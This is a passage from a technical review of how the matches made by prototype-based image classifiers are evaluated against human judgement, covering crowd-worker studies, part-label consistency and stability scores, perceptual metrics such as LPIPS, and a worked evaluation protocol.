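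Schlinge and colleagues say they expected this result, since PIP-Net trains on altered pictures to reduce the influence of such changes. Its stability is useful, but the alignment loss rewards it. A more demanding test would use alterations that people ignore and that were not used in training. Even passing that test would show only that the network recognises a patch after a small change, which is much easier than judging whether the heads of two different birds look alike.

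## What people report when shown the model's matches

Other researchers have shown people a network's ordinary matches and asked whether the patches look alike, because test cases built to produce mismatches can't show how often ordinary matches look wrong.

### Ratings compared with scores

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) asked crowd workers to rate the matches made by two networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree classifies a photograph by checking one prototype after another along the branches of a tree. Participants saw regions of a bird photograph next to the prototypes the network had matched them to, and rated each pair from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar). The researchers hid the network's scores and replaced the species names with numbers so that neither could influence the ratings.

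The studies used two tasks. In the distinction task, participants saw ProtoPNet's explanations for four species and chose the species they thought was correct. In the agreement task, they saw the explanation for a single prediction and judged whether the prediction was right. Half of the predictions were. Fifty people took part in each study, but they were divided among ten sets of images, so only five people rated each match.

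For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, so the network's similarity score for two patches barely predicted how similar a person would find them.

ProtoPNet's scores aren't comparable from one photograph to the next, so Kim and colleagues used its ranking of the prototypes. The rank correlation with people's average ratings was −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task. Both results lean towards agreement between people and the network, because Kim and colleagues treat a negative correlation as the sign of agreement. That makes sense if rank 1 is the network's best match, since ratings should then fall as the rank number rises.

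Neither correlation was statistically significant, with p-values of 0.49 and 0.12. These are the p-values that ten data points would give, presumably one for each rank from first to tenth. With so few points, a correlation must be about 0.65 in size to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold, and about 0.87 to pass the stricter 0.001 that Kim and colleagues set. The test could easily have missed moderate agreement. Kim and colleagues conclude that the network's similarity differs from people's. The ProtoTree figure supports this, but the ProtoPNet data are too sparse to settle the matter.

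### Good prototypes, poor matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, raised several objections to this design:

- People differ in what they mean by "somewhat similar", which makes fine-grained ratings unreliable.
- The rectangles around the patches often included areas that the network had hardly used.
- Participants had to choose between species, though nothing suggested that they knew the fine distinctions among 200 kinds of bird.
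- The study covered only two prototype networks and one collection of images.
- Hiding the scores and grouping the prototypes by species changed the explanation from the one the network actually uses.

They ran a larger study with six prototype networks, trained on images of birds, cars, and a mixture of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. Three were ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and TesNet. The others were Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes consist of small pieces that can shift position; SPARROW, which has extra training terms meant to make prototypes more coherent; and ProtoPool, in which several classes share a prototype. For comparison, they added ACE, which finds recurring image fragments by clustering a trained network's features and is not itself a classifier.

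Crowd workers saw two items from different methods side by side and could accept one, both or neither. In one experiment, the items were prototypes, and a good prototype had to highlight only identifying parts of the animal or car. In another, each item was a match between a prototype and a region of a new photograph, and workers judged whether the two marked regions were alike. The researchers used the prototypes that mattered most to each classification and outlined only the area where the network's response was strongest.

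| Method | Prototypes accepted as good parts | Matches judged alike |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.18% | 42.98% |
| ProtoTree | 89.56% | 34.97% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.50% | 40.41% |
| ProtoPool | 61.11% | 31.71% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26% | 35.03% |
| ACE | 53.25% | 30.56% |
| SPARROW | 51.79% | 36.74% |

The middle column shows how often workers judged that a prototype represents something real and recognisable, which they almost always did for TesNet. The last column shows how often they judged that a new photograph looks like the prototype it was matched to, and no method reached even half. ProtoTree shows most clearly that a method can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. Workers accepted nearly nine in ten of its prototypes but only about a third of its matches. A page of clean, well-chosen prototypes is therefore little evidence that new inputs will resemble them.

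Davoodi and colleagues attribute the poor matches to the networks' training, which only requires a photograph to be closer to a prototype of its own class than to those of other classes. A photograph can meet that requirement without being similar to the prototype. They saw an extreme case with TesNet, which reached about 88 per cent accuracy on the seven classes of cats and dogs with one prototype per class. Every wolf had to match the same patch of one wolf, and the matched regions looked very little alike.

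### Predicting the decision from the labels

The same researchers also tested whether people could tell which class a network had chosen from the matches behind its decision. They showed workers the ten highest-scoring matches for a photograph. Each match came with a number standing for its class and a confidence level, set at 100 per cent for the best match and scaled down for the others. Workers guessed the class correctly for 96.01 per cent of ProtoPNet's explanations and 92.86 per cent of TesNet's.

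People could predict ProtoPNet's decisions almost perfectly, although workers in the other experiment rejected about 60 per cent of its most important matches. The people predicting its decisions probably didn't need the pictures. Suppose six of the ten matches, including the three with the highest confidence, have class number 90, and the other four have four different numbers. A worker would answer 90 even without seeing the photographs. The instructions encouraged this by telling workers to look at the class numbers and explaining that the network's decision depends on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are.

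ProtoPool's result fits this explanation. Each of its prototypes appeared with three class numbers instead of one, which makes counting much less useful, and workers predicted only 48.77 per cent of its decisions.

The distinction task in *HIVE* comes close to showing what happens without these cues. ProtoPNet had classified all the photographs in it correctly, so choosing the correct species was the same as predicting the network's decision. Participants who saw no scores chose correctly 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The pictures evidently helped, but far less than class numbers and confidence levels seem to. The two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison. A better test would show one group the full explanation and another the same numbers without pictures.

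Davoodi and colleagues also kept only photographs for which the ten best matches were enough to reproduce the network's decision. They were enough for 12 per cent of ProtoPool's decisions about birds, and keeping 100 of its 202 prototypes raised the figure only to 39 per cent. ProtoPNet passed this check for most photographs. This is consistent with the earlier finding that certainty about a bird's classification takes 239 scores on average, because Davoodi and colleagues tested only whether the decision stayed the same when the other scores were removed. The stricter count includes enough scores that no possible values of the others could change the decision.

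The high success rate shows that people can follow the network's final step, in which it adds up the evidence for each class. Following this step helps someone who wants to know how the network reached its answer, but someone deciding whether to trust the answer needs the pictures to judge whether the evidence is good.

Whether the objection about hidden scores applies depends on what is being tested. People need to see the scores if the test is whether they can follow the network's arithmetic. But the scores should be hidden when the aim is to find out whether two patches look alike, because a participant who sees "97 per cent" may just agree with it.

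### What the answers depend on

Davoodi and colleagues avoided rating scales, but their percentages still depend on choices that have nothing to do with the networks.

The result may also depend on the wording of the question. Workers had to decide whether the marked regions were "conceptually" close. The instructions gave a face and a pair of paws as an example of regions that are not, and described a good pair as both visually and conceptually similar. They didn't explain how to judge two wings of different colours, which are the same body part but may not look alike. Nearly every question about overall similarity has this problem, so 40.41 per cent could be too low for someone interested in body parts and too high for someone interested in plumage. Asking separately about colour, shape and body part would give several figures that are easier to interpret. A vision-language model could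 also describe each match in words, but Elhadri and colleagues point out that such a description only reports what that second model detects.

Davoodi and colleagues suggest that Deformable ProtoPNet and SPARROW did worse partly because they mark smaller regions, which leave less room for incidental similarity around the edges. A designer could presumably improve a network's results by drawing larger outlines, without changing any of its matches.

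Whether workers accept a match may also depend on the other pair on the screen. They accepted 49.02 per cent of ProtoPNet's matches when the other pair came from TesNet, but only 31.18 per cent when it came from ACE. Each figure rests on roughly 95 comparisons, so chance could explain part of the gap. But workers could accept both pairs or neither, which was meant to give each method an absolute score, and such a score should not depend on the other pair. Small differences in the table therefore mean little. TesNet leads ProtoPNet there by 2.6 points, yet when workers had to choose between the two, they picked ProtoPNet's match 50.38 per cent of the time.

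To qualify, workers also had to answer seven practice pairs exactly as the researchers expected, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed further check questions hidden in the task. These are sensible precautions against careless clicking, but they may also screen out careful people whose sense of similarity differs from the researchers'.

More fundamentally, nobody knows what a good score would be. A score of 43 per cent would be respectable if workers accepted only 60 per cent of pairs that an ornithologist had chosen as close matches, but poor if they accepted 30 per cent of randomly paired bird parts. The study included neither comparison. *ProDG* (2026), which presents a method for generating pictures of prototypes, includes a user study with something closer to a baseline. Participants choose which of two explanations better fits an image, one drawn from the classes that the network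 responded to most strongly and the other from random classes.

Both studies used crowd workers, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that bird experts might evaluate a bird classifier differently. Experts might accept more matches, either because they notice subtler similarities or because they recognise the species. A study could recruit both experts and beginners and hide everything outside the matched patches, which would make the species harder to recognise.

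### Do explanations make people too trusting?

In the agreement task, participants rated their confidence that a prediction was correct on a scale from 1 to 4, with a neutral point of 2.5. For ProtoPNet, the average was 3.0 for correct predictions and 2.4 for wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the averages were 2.8 and 2.7, so its explanations barely helped people notice mistakes. When Kim and colleagues reduced the answers to "correct" or "incorrect", participants were right about ProtoPNet 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

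The average over all predictions was 2.7 for both networks, although half the predictions were wrong. Kim and colleagues call this a small but significant **confirmation bias**, meaning that people who see an explanation tend to believe the prediction it supports. The bias could also affect similarity ratings. Participants gave ProtoPNet's prototypes an average of 2.9 out of 4 when they believed the species was correct and about 2.0 when they didn't. They may have chosen the species whose prototypes looked most similar, as the researchers assume, or they may have settled on a species first and then found its prototypes more similar.

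The 2.7 figure is weak evidence that explanations cause the bias. Someone who expects software to be right more often than not would answer above 2.5 even without an explanation, and the study had no group that saw only the predictions.

Participants valued the explanations more than their performance seems to justify. Those in ProtoPNet's agreement task did only slightly better than guessing. Yet they said, on average, that they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 85.7 per cent accurate for low-risk uses and 89.3 per cent for high-risk ones. ProtoPNet's accuracy was 79.9 per cent.

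*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study that did include a comparison group. It tested an agent that drives a simulated racing car, with prototypes that represent typical situations in which the agent takes a certain action. Twenty-five people saw the prototypes and another 25 did not. In unfamiliar conditions where the agent failed, people who had not seen the prototypes tended to overestimate how safe it was, while those who had seen them gave more accurate ratings. The prototypes did not raise people's confidence overall. Explanations by example can therefore make people more sceptical when scepticism is warranted, though judging a driving scene is very different from comparing two patches of feathers.

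### Letting users split a prototype

Some prototypes confuse people because they mix several things, such as a bird's head and its wing. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, let users repair such prototypes. They worked with PIP-Net, which gives each patch one number per prototype. The procedure has four steps:

1. An algorithm looks at the patches that best match each prototype and groups them by how similar the network's own features are. It selects the ten prototypes whose groups lie furthest apart.
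2. A user decides whether each of these prototypes is inconsistent and, if so, labels its patches "Concept A", "Concept B" or "Something Else".
3. The network gets a copy of the prototype, and training adjusts only the original and the copy. For a patch labelled A, the loss is −log(p), where p is the patch's number for the original prototype. For a patch labelled B, it is the same formula with the number for the copy. A further term pushes both numbers below about 0.1 for patches that belong to neither concept.
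4. The user judges whether the two new prototypes are more consistent than the old one.

Fifty-four people took part, 18 for each of three collections of images.

| Images | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Split prototypes judged more consistent | Agreement between users on labels | Agreement between users and the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% | 92% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% | 78% |
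| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% | 54% |

The share judged inconsistent can't be generalised to all prototypes, because the algorithm had picked the ten most suspicious ones. The result in the last column is more surprising. The algorithm grouped the bird patches using only the network's features, yet users assigned 92 per cent of them to the same concepts. This is some of the best evidence here that distances in a latent space can follow differences that people see. But these were the easiest cases, since the groups lay unusually far apart, and telling a head from a wing is much easier than judging whether two heads look alike.

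The improvement after splitting is less convincing as evidence of resemblance. The people who judged the new prototypes had just taught the network how to separate them, so good ratings may mainly reflect successful training. Michalski and colleagues didn't ask users to compare their split with a random one or with someone else's. That comparison would be especially informative for cats and dogs, where users agreed on only half the labels. Michalski and colleagues suspect that many of those prototypes mixed more than two concepts, so users who had to choose between A and B divided the concepts differently. If so, a prototype split to suit one user may make little sense to another.

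Splitting the ten bird prototypes automatically left the network's accuracy at 84.3 per cent and raised the share of their best-matching patches that contain the same body part from 0.84 to 0.90. But on computer-generated birds, accuracy declined as the number of splits grew. The work took users six to ten minutes and around 100 decisions, so repairing hundreds of prototypes this way would be laborious.

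### Asking people to find the match

Asking a question with a right answer avoids many of the problems with ratings. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) showed 120 people what a prototype responds to, then asked which of four regions in a new image the network had matched with it. Participants succeed if their idea of what the prototype represents leads them to pick the same region as the network, so they don't have to decide whether two regions are similar enough.

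People found the right region 69 per cent of the time for DisParQ, which divides each image into at most 16 kinds of part and learns them without class labels. They did so 60 per cent of the time for PIP-Net and 53 per cent for CFM, a method built on an encoder trained with captions. Guessing evenly among the four regions would give 25 per cent. If people guessed this way whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 59, 47 and 37 per cent of cases respectively.

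These results look better than the 43 per cent of TesNet's matches that Davoodi's workers accepted, but the task is easier. If one region shows a wheel and the others show a door, a window and a headlight, a person only has to recognise that the prototype stands for wheels. The wheel could still look quite unlike the examples, so a harder version of the task would show a wheel in all four regions.

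Choosing the right region also doesn't prove that the person and the network rely on the same features, since the network could be responding to compression traces there. Pardyl and colleagues warn that even visually coherent concepts may encode spurious correlations. To detect such correlations, researchers have to change the image as well as ask people about it.

Many researchers do neither. *Engram Memory Network* (2026), which presents another prototype-based classifier, calls human judgements ideal for evaluating visual similarity but infeasible at scale. It uses LPIPS and a related measure, DISTS, instead.

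## Measures that do not rely on the model's own distance

An automatic score can cover every match a network makes, which no group of volunteers could do. But if training could have improved the score without making the matched patches look more alike, the score does not test resemblance. The network's own distance has this problem, and several scores that seem separate from the network partly share it.

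### What a measure can share with the network

Any evaluation has to take one thing from the network, which is the match on display. The standard for judging that match should come from elsewhere. There are four ways in which it may not:

- The measure and the network can share parameters. Training then changes both together, as it does with ProtoPNet's latent distance.
- They can share pretrained weights, or an earlier stage of training on the same photographs. Both may then ignore the same visible differences, so the measure confirms the network's mistakes.
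- They can share labels. If a measure rewards telling species apart, a network trained on species names will do well whether or not its matches look alike.
- Designers can tune the network against the measure. Suppose 20 versions of a network all deserve a score of 0.50, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the 20 will still score about 0.56 on average.

A measure can avoid all four and still be a poor one, as the distance between raw pixels shows.

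### Scores from labelled body parts

The standard collection of bird photographs comes with points that mark the beak, wings, tail and other parts of each bird. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, used these points to score prototypes. They considered rating studies laborious and subjective, and wanted a result that anyone could reproduce. For each prototype and each test photograph x of its species, they do the following:

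1. They enlarge the network's map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and find the highest point.
2. They centre a box of fixed size on that point.
3. They write down a list o(x), with a 1 for every labelled part inside the box and a 0 for every other part.

The average of these lists over all the test photographs, a(p), gives the share of photographs in which each part fell inside the box. A prototype counts as consistent if its largest share reaches a threshold μ. For a network with M prototypes,

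consistency = (1/M) Σⱼ [max a(pⱼ) ≥ μ]

where the square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The stability score adds noise ξ to each photograph and checks whether the list stays the same:

stability = (1/M) Σⱼ (share of photographs x for which o(x) = o(x + ξ))

Take an invented network with two prototypes, P and Q, and five test photographs. The table shows which parts fall inside the box.

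| Photograph | P | P with noise | Q | Q with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | beak, crown | beak, crown | wing | wing |
| 2 | beak, crown | beak | wing | tail |
| 3 | beak | beak | tail | tail |
| 4 | beak, crown | beak, crown | wing | wing |
| 5 | wing | wing | beak | wing |

The beak falls inside P's box in four of the five photographs, a share of 0.8. Q's highest share is 0.6, for the wing. If μ is 0.8, only P is consistent and the network's consistency is 0.5. Noise leaves P's list unchanged in four photographs and Q's in three, so stability is the average of 0.8 and 0.6, or 0.7. P's match in photograph 5 counts as stable even though it is on the wrong part of the bird.

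These scores do well on the four conditions. The network determines where the box goes, but people decided which part of the bird is there. Shrinking the latent space does not move the highest point, so it changes neither score. ProtoPNet also trains on species names without part labels.

The scores depend on how researchers draw the box. Enlarging a coarse map can put the box in the wrong place, and a larger box contains more parts. A box as large as the photograph would make every prototype perfectly stable. Researchers therefore need to use the same box for every network they compare.

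Both scores also use only photographs of the prototype's own species, so they miss some cases where a prototype's responses don't match visible resemblance. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a prototype responds to the wing of a chipping sparrow but must not respond to the almost identical wing of a field sparrow. That prototype could still have perfect consistency and stability scores.

Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, compared seven networks on these scores, taking some of the older figures from earlier papers. Their network, OPAL, fixes five prototypes per species, all at right angles to one another, before training the encoder to fit them. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet, and LucidPPN handles colour separately from shape and texture.

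| Network | Consistency | Stability under random noise |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |

Fewer than 30% of ProtoPNet's prototypes reliably match one body part. ProtoPShare has the lowest consistency but is slightly more stable than ProtoPNet. This is possible because a match can stay in place under noise without being on the right part.

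Huang and colleagues found that consistency and stability both tend to rise with accuracy, but accuracy is a poor substitute for them. LucidPPN is twice as consistent as ProtoPool but 4 percentage points less accurate. Carretero and colleagues removed two components from OPAL, one that makes prototypes compete for each location and one that ties each prototype to a single location. Accuracy fell only from 85.6 to 85.0 per cent, while consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1.

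**Purity**, which PIP-Net's designers used, is the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that contain the same labelled part. If eight patches show beaks and two show tails, purity is 0.8. Using only the ten best patches makes a prototype look better than it should, because a user will mostly see more ordinary matches. Consistency is stricter because it covers every test photograph of the species.

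PIP-Net's high purity, 0.93 with a modern encoder, is partly due to its fine grid. Its designers changed the encoder to divide a photograph into 28 by 28 cells instead of the usual 7 by 7. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, this puts the cells 8 pixels apart instead of 32, so the model can locate a patch much more precisely. When Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) used the usual grid in *ProtoQuant*, PIP-Net's purity fell to 0.34. The grid may not explain the whole drop, because they also trained much less of PIP-Net's encoder than its designers had. ProtoPNet has a purity of 0.46, and Janusz and colleagues' own model, ProtoQuant, which builds its prototypes on an unchanged encoder, has 0.47.

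### Birds assembled from known parts

The label "wing" doesn't record whether two wings look alike. FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, provides more of that information. Each of its 50 kinds of bird has a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, chosen from 26 parts, so researchers know whether two birds have the same wings and which pixels show them.

Michalski and colleagues used this collection to develop their method for splitting prototypes. They scored each prototype by its pattern purity, 1/k, where k is the number of different combinations of parts among its ten best patches. Even one stray match can lower this score sharply, but the score only roughly reflects how common stray matches are. If nine patches show a beak and one shows a tail, k is 2 and the score is 0.5. Five beaks and five tails also score 0.5, although ordinary purity would be 0.9 in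 the first case and 0.5 in the second.

In this experiment, Michalski and colleagues used the part maps to select the prototypes for splitting, to automate the split, and then to verify the result. A high score shows that the procedure can separate parts when someone supplies the correct answer. It would be stronger evidence about the network if they had used the maps only for the final check.

Janusz and colleagues report an overall FunnyBirds score of 0.73 for ProtoQuant, compared with 0.48 for ProtoPNet and 0.68 for InfoDisent, another prototype-based method. The benchmark removes or changes parts of a bird and checks whether the explanation changes as it should, so it mainly tests faithfulness, though the known parts make it possible to test resemblance too. Its birds are generated images, which are much cleaner than photographs, so a network could score well on the benchmark and still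 match real birds by blur or compression traces.

### Frozen perceptual metrics

Most image collections have no part labels, so a common substitute is LPIPS, which compares images using the internal features of an already trained network, weighted to fit people's judgments of image similarity. LPIPS's parameters stay frozen, so training a new prototype network cannot change it.

*Engram Memory Network* describes EMN, a classifier that stores 2,000 whole training images and explains each decision by showing the three that contributed most. EMN's designers measured the LPIPS distance between each input and its top prototype, with lower values meaning that the images are more alike. They did the same for four other networks, including ProtoPFormer, which, like ProtoViT, uses a newer type of encoder. They left ProtoVAE, which draws its prototypes with a decoder, out of the tests on skin lesions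 and birds because its pictures were too blurry.

| Images | EMN | ProtoPFormer | ProtoViT | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.170 | 0.306 | 0.659 | 0.671 | 0.233 |
| Skin lesions | 0.350 | 0.540 | 0.469 | 0.519 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.538 | 0.623 | 0.626 | 0.695 | 0.750 |
| Birds | 0.644 | 0.677 | 0.682 | 0.679 | – |

EMN has the lowest distance everywhere, but on birds its lead is only about 5 per cent. The figure of 0.644 is hard to interpret without the distance between two random photographs of the same species. The comparison with ProtoPNet is also weak here, since ProtoPNet identified only 22.4 per cent of the birds in these experiments, while Chen and colleagues reached at least 76.1 per cent with it on cropped photographs.

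LPIPS distance also depends on the number of stored images. On CIFAR-10, increasing EMN's store from 200 to 5,000 images lowered its LPIPS distance from 0.575 to 0.534, while accuracy barely changed. A larger store is more likely to contain a close match, which benefits the user. But a comparison of how well two networks choose their matches should give both the same number of stored images.

LPIPS shares no parameters with EMN and does not appear in its training loss, but their pretraining probably overlaps. EMN's encoder starts from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and LPIPS normally uses a network trained on the same collection. If neither responds to a difference that people would notice, LPIPS will give good scores to matches that people would reject. DISTS, which is also reported, works in a similar way to LPIPS, so agreement between the two adds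 little.

Another measure in the same paper estimates how much information about the input EMN's prototypes contain, and it sometimes disagrees with LPIPS. Removing two training terms that control how EMN uses its prototypes improved this measure from 0.121 to 0.149 but worsened the LPIPS distance from 0.540 to 0.582. Both measures are independent of the network's own distance, so that independence is not a reason to trust one over the other.

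### Labels withheld from training

EMN's designers also tested their network with labels it had not seen in training. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups of five. The trees group, for example, includes oaks and pines. They trained EMN and three of the other networks on the group names alone, then checked how often the top prototype came from the same class as the input. The rate was 39.9 per cent for EMN, 19.5 for ProtoPFormer, 15.9 for ProtoViT and 2.3 for ProtoPNet.

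The paper gives the chance level as 1 per cent, which is right for a random choice among all 100 classes. But these networks had learned the groups. A network that always found the right group and then picked a class from it at random would succeed 20 per cent of the time, almost exactly ProtoPFormer's result. A fully collapsed network would do no better, because it would place all five kinds of tree at the same point. If 20 per cent counts as zero, EMN is about a quarter of the way to a perfect score.

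This is a good test because a network gains nothing in training by separating oaks from pines. But it may have learned such distinctions in pretraining. Lions and tigers, for instance, share a CIFAR-100 group but have separate ImageNet labels, so an encoder pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to tell them apart. Researchers could check for this by running the same test on the encoder before further training. If it scored above 39.9 per cent, the later training would have removed distinctions instead of discovering them.

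### How a test becomes a training target

Networks often do best on the measures that most resemble their training. LucidPPN has by far the highest consistency in the comparison of seven networks. Carretero and colleagues suggest that this is partly because it is trained with object-part masks from another model, PDiscoNet. These masks carry much of the same information as the human labels that determine the score. Guiding prototypes towards body parts is a sensible design and may well give users better explanations, but a high consistency score then mostly shows that the guidance worked.

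PIP-Net, which trains on altered copies of each picture, has the highest stability. Schlinge and colleagues added changes of colour and brightness to the training of every network in their comparison "due to our consistency evaluation". They kept 30 per cent of the photographs for the final test and chose settings using the rest. This prevents tuning to particular photographs, but a network can still learn to withstand the kind of change that the test applies.

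Many of the 22 measures in the comparison are also computed from the network's own similarities. One is the average angle between prototypes of different classes, where a larger angle counts as better. ProtoPNet's separation cost already pushes the classes apart, so a large angle may again show only that training worked. Only the measures that use part labels or an outline of the bird bring in outside information.

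If a designer added LPIPS to the training loss, the network could lower it by choosing matches that look more alike or by favouring pictures for which LPIPS is wrong. The final LPIPS value would be low either way, so, like a small latent distance, it could not show whether the matches looked alike. Choosing settings by a score has a milder form of the same effect. When Willard and colleagues chose settings partly by their prototype quality score, that score rose, but only a different measure could confirm that the prototypes had improved.

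### Checking a score against people

An independent measure still has to agree with what people see. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) checked this for a score used on a related problem. They broke down the internal activity of several image networks into features and trained the features of different networks to correspond. To score a correspondence, they trained a simple classifier on a few features of one network and applied it unchanged to the matching features of another. They counted the match as good if the classifier still worked.

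Eight volunteers, all colleagues or relatives, then looked at the pictures that activated one feature most strongly. They chose which of two other sets was more similar. One set belonged to the matching feature in the other network and the other to a random feature. Over 2,063 trials, they picked the matching feature with these frequencies:

| Type of match | Correct choices | Share recognised, allowing for guesses |
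|---|---|---|
| Control, trained without any alignment | 0.517 | 3% |
| Aligned, but with a bad score | 0.586 | 17% |
| Aligned, with a good score | 0.665 | 33% |

The last column assumes that people guessed whenever they saw no connection, and that half of those guesses were right. After allowing for differences between people and between features, Dhimoila and colleagues found that the odds of a correct choice were 1.50 times as high for good scores as for bad ones, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.24 to 1.81. The score therefore reflects something people can see, but about two thirds of the time people could not recognise even the matches with good scores.

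The check covered only extreme cases. The transferred classifier was more than 90 per cent accurate in the good matches and less than 20 per cent accurate in the bad ones. It is unknown whether the score can rank two middling matches. The control consisted of trained features, so it doesn't show how well people would do with a network that had learned nothing.

The results differed far more between features than between people. The estimated odds of a correct choice were nearly five times as high for a feature one standard deviation easier than average, but only about a fifth higher for a participant one standard deviation better than average. A similar study of prototypes should therefore test many prototypes a few times each, rather than collect many answers about a few prototypes.

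Researchers who study language models often rely less on human judgements by having one language model describe a feature and another grade the description. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, object that this explains one black box with another. Their WeightLens method derives descriptions directly from a network's weights, although they still use a language model to grade the results. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.1 investigate components of smaller language models and GPT-5 match its descriptions with those that human researchers had published. The descriptions appeared to agree well, but Claude showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one of the six tasks, and it could guess others from superficial clues. The published answers weren't always reliable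 either. One component reportedly attends to the previous word or word fragment, but it attended most to that position in only 42 per cent of 150 texts.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a team has designed a prototype network for birds and wants to know whether its matches look alike. The figures below are invented.

1. **Fix the measure before training.** The team chooses consistency and writes down the box size, the threshold and the method for locating a patch. It also decides how many matches per photograph to examine. Schlinge and colleagues use the five strongest for their measures of prototype quality, since users see only a few. The team states in advance what result would count against the network.

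2. **Hold out labels as well as photographs.** Part labels stay out of training, and so do part masks from other models. The team also trains a second copy of the network on bird families alone and keeps the species names for testing. It chooses all settings on one set of photographs and uses the final set once.

3. **Include an untrained network.** The team gives the same design random weights, selects prototypes in the usual way and computes the same score. This matters because an untrained network can score well above zero, as one did in Vera's comparison. The team also tests the pretrained encoder before it has learned any bird species. If consistency is 12 per cent with random weights, 38 per cent with the pretrained encoder and 45 per cent after full training, learning the species added only 7 percentage points.

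4. **Validate on a human sample.** The team picks 200 prototypes at random. For each, a person sees the prototype and two patches from new photographs, one that the network places close to the prototype and one that it places further away. Both patches show the same body part of the same species, so neither label can give the answer away, and the team hides all scores. If people choose the closer patch as the better likeness 124 times, the rate is 62 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 55 to 69. The network's distance then contains some information about visible likeness beyond species and body part, but not much. The team can run LPIPS on the same 200 choices to see how well it could stand in for people.

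5. **Report disagreement with the network's own distance.** In the other 76 cases, people preferred the patch that the network had placed further away. Some of these will be close calls, so the team asks several more people about each one and publishes the clear disagreements with their pictures. It then looks for a common cause, for instance by compressing all the photographs equally and computing the distances again. LPIPS can help here too. If it sides with people in most of the clear disagreements, the team can use it to search the rest of the collection for similar errors. If it sides with the network, shared pretraining is a likely reason, and the team needs a different measure.
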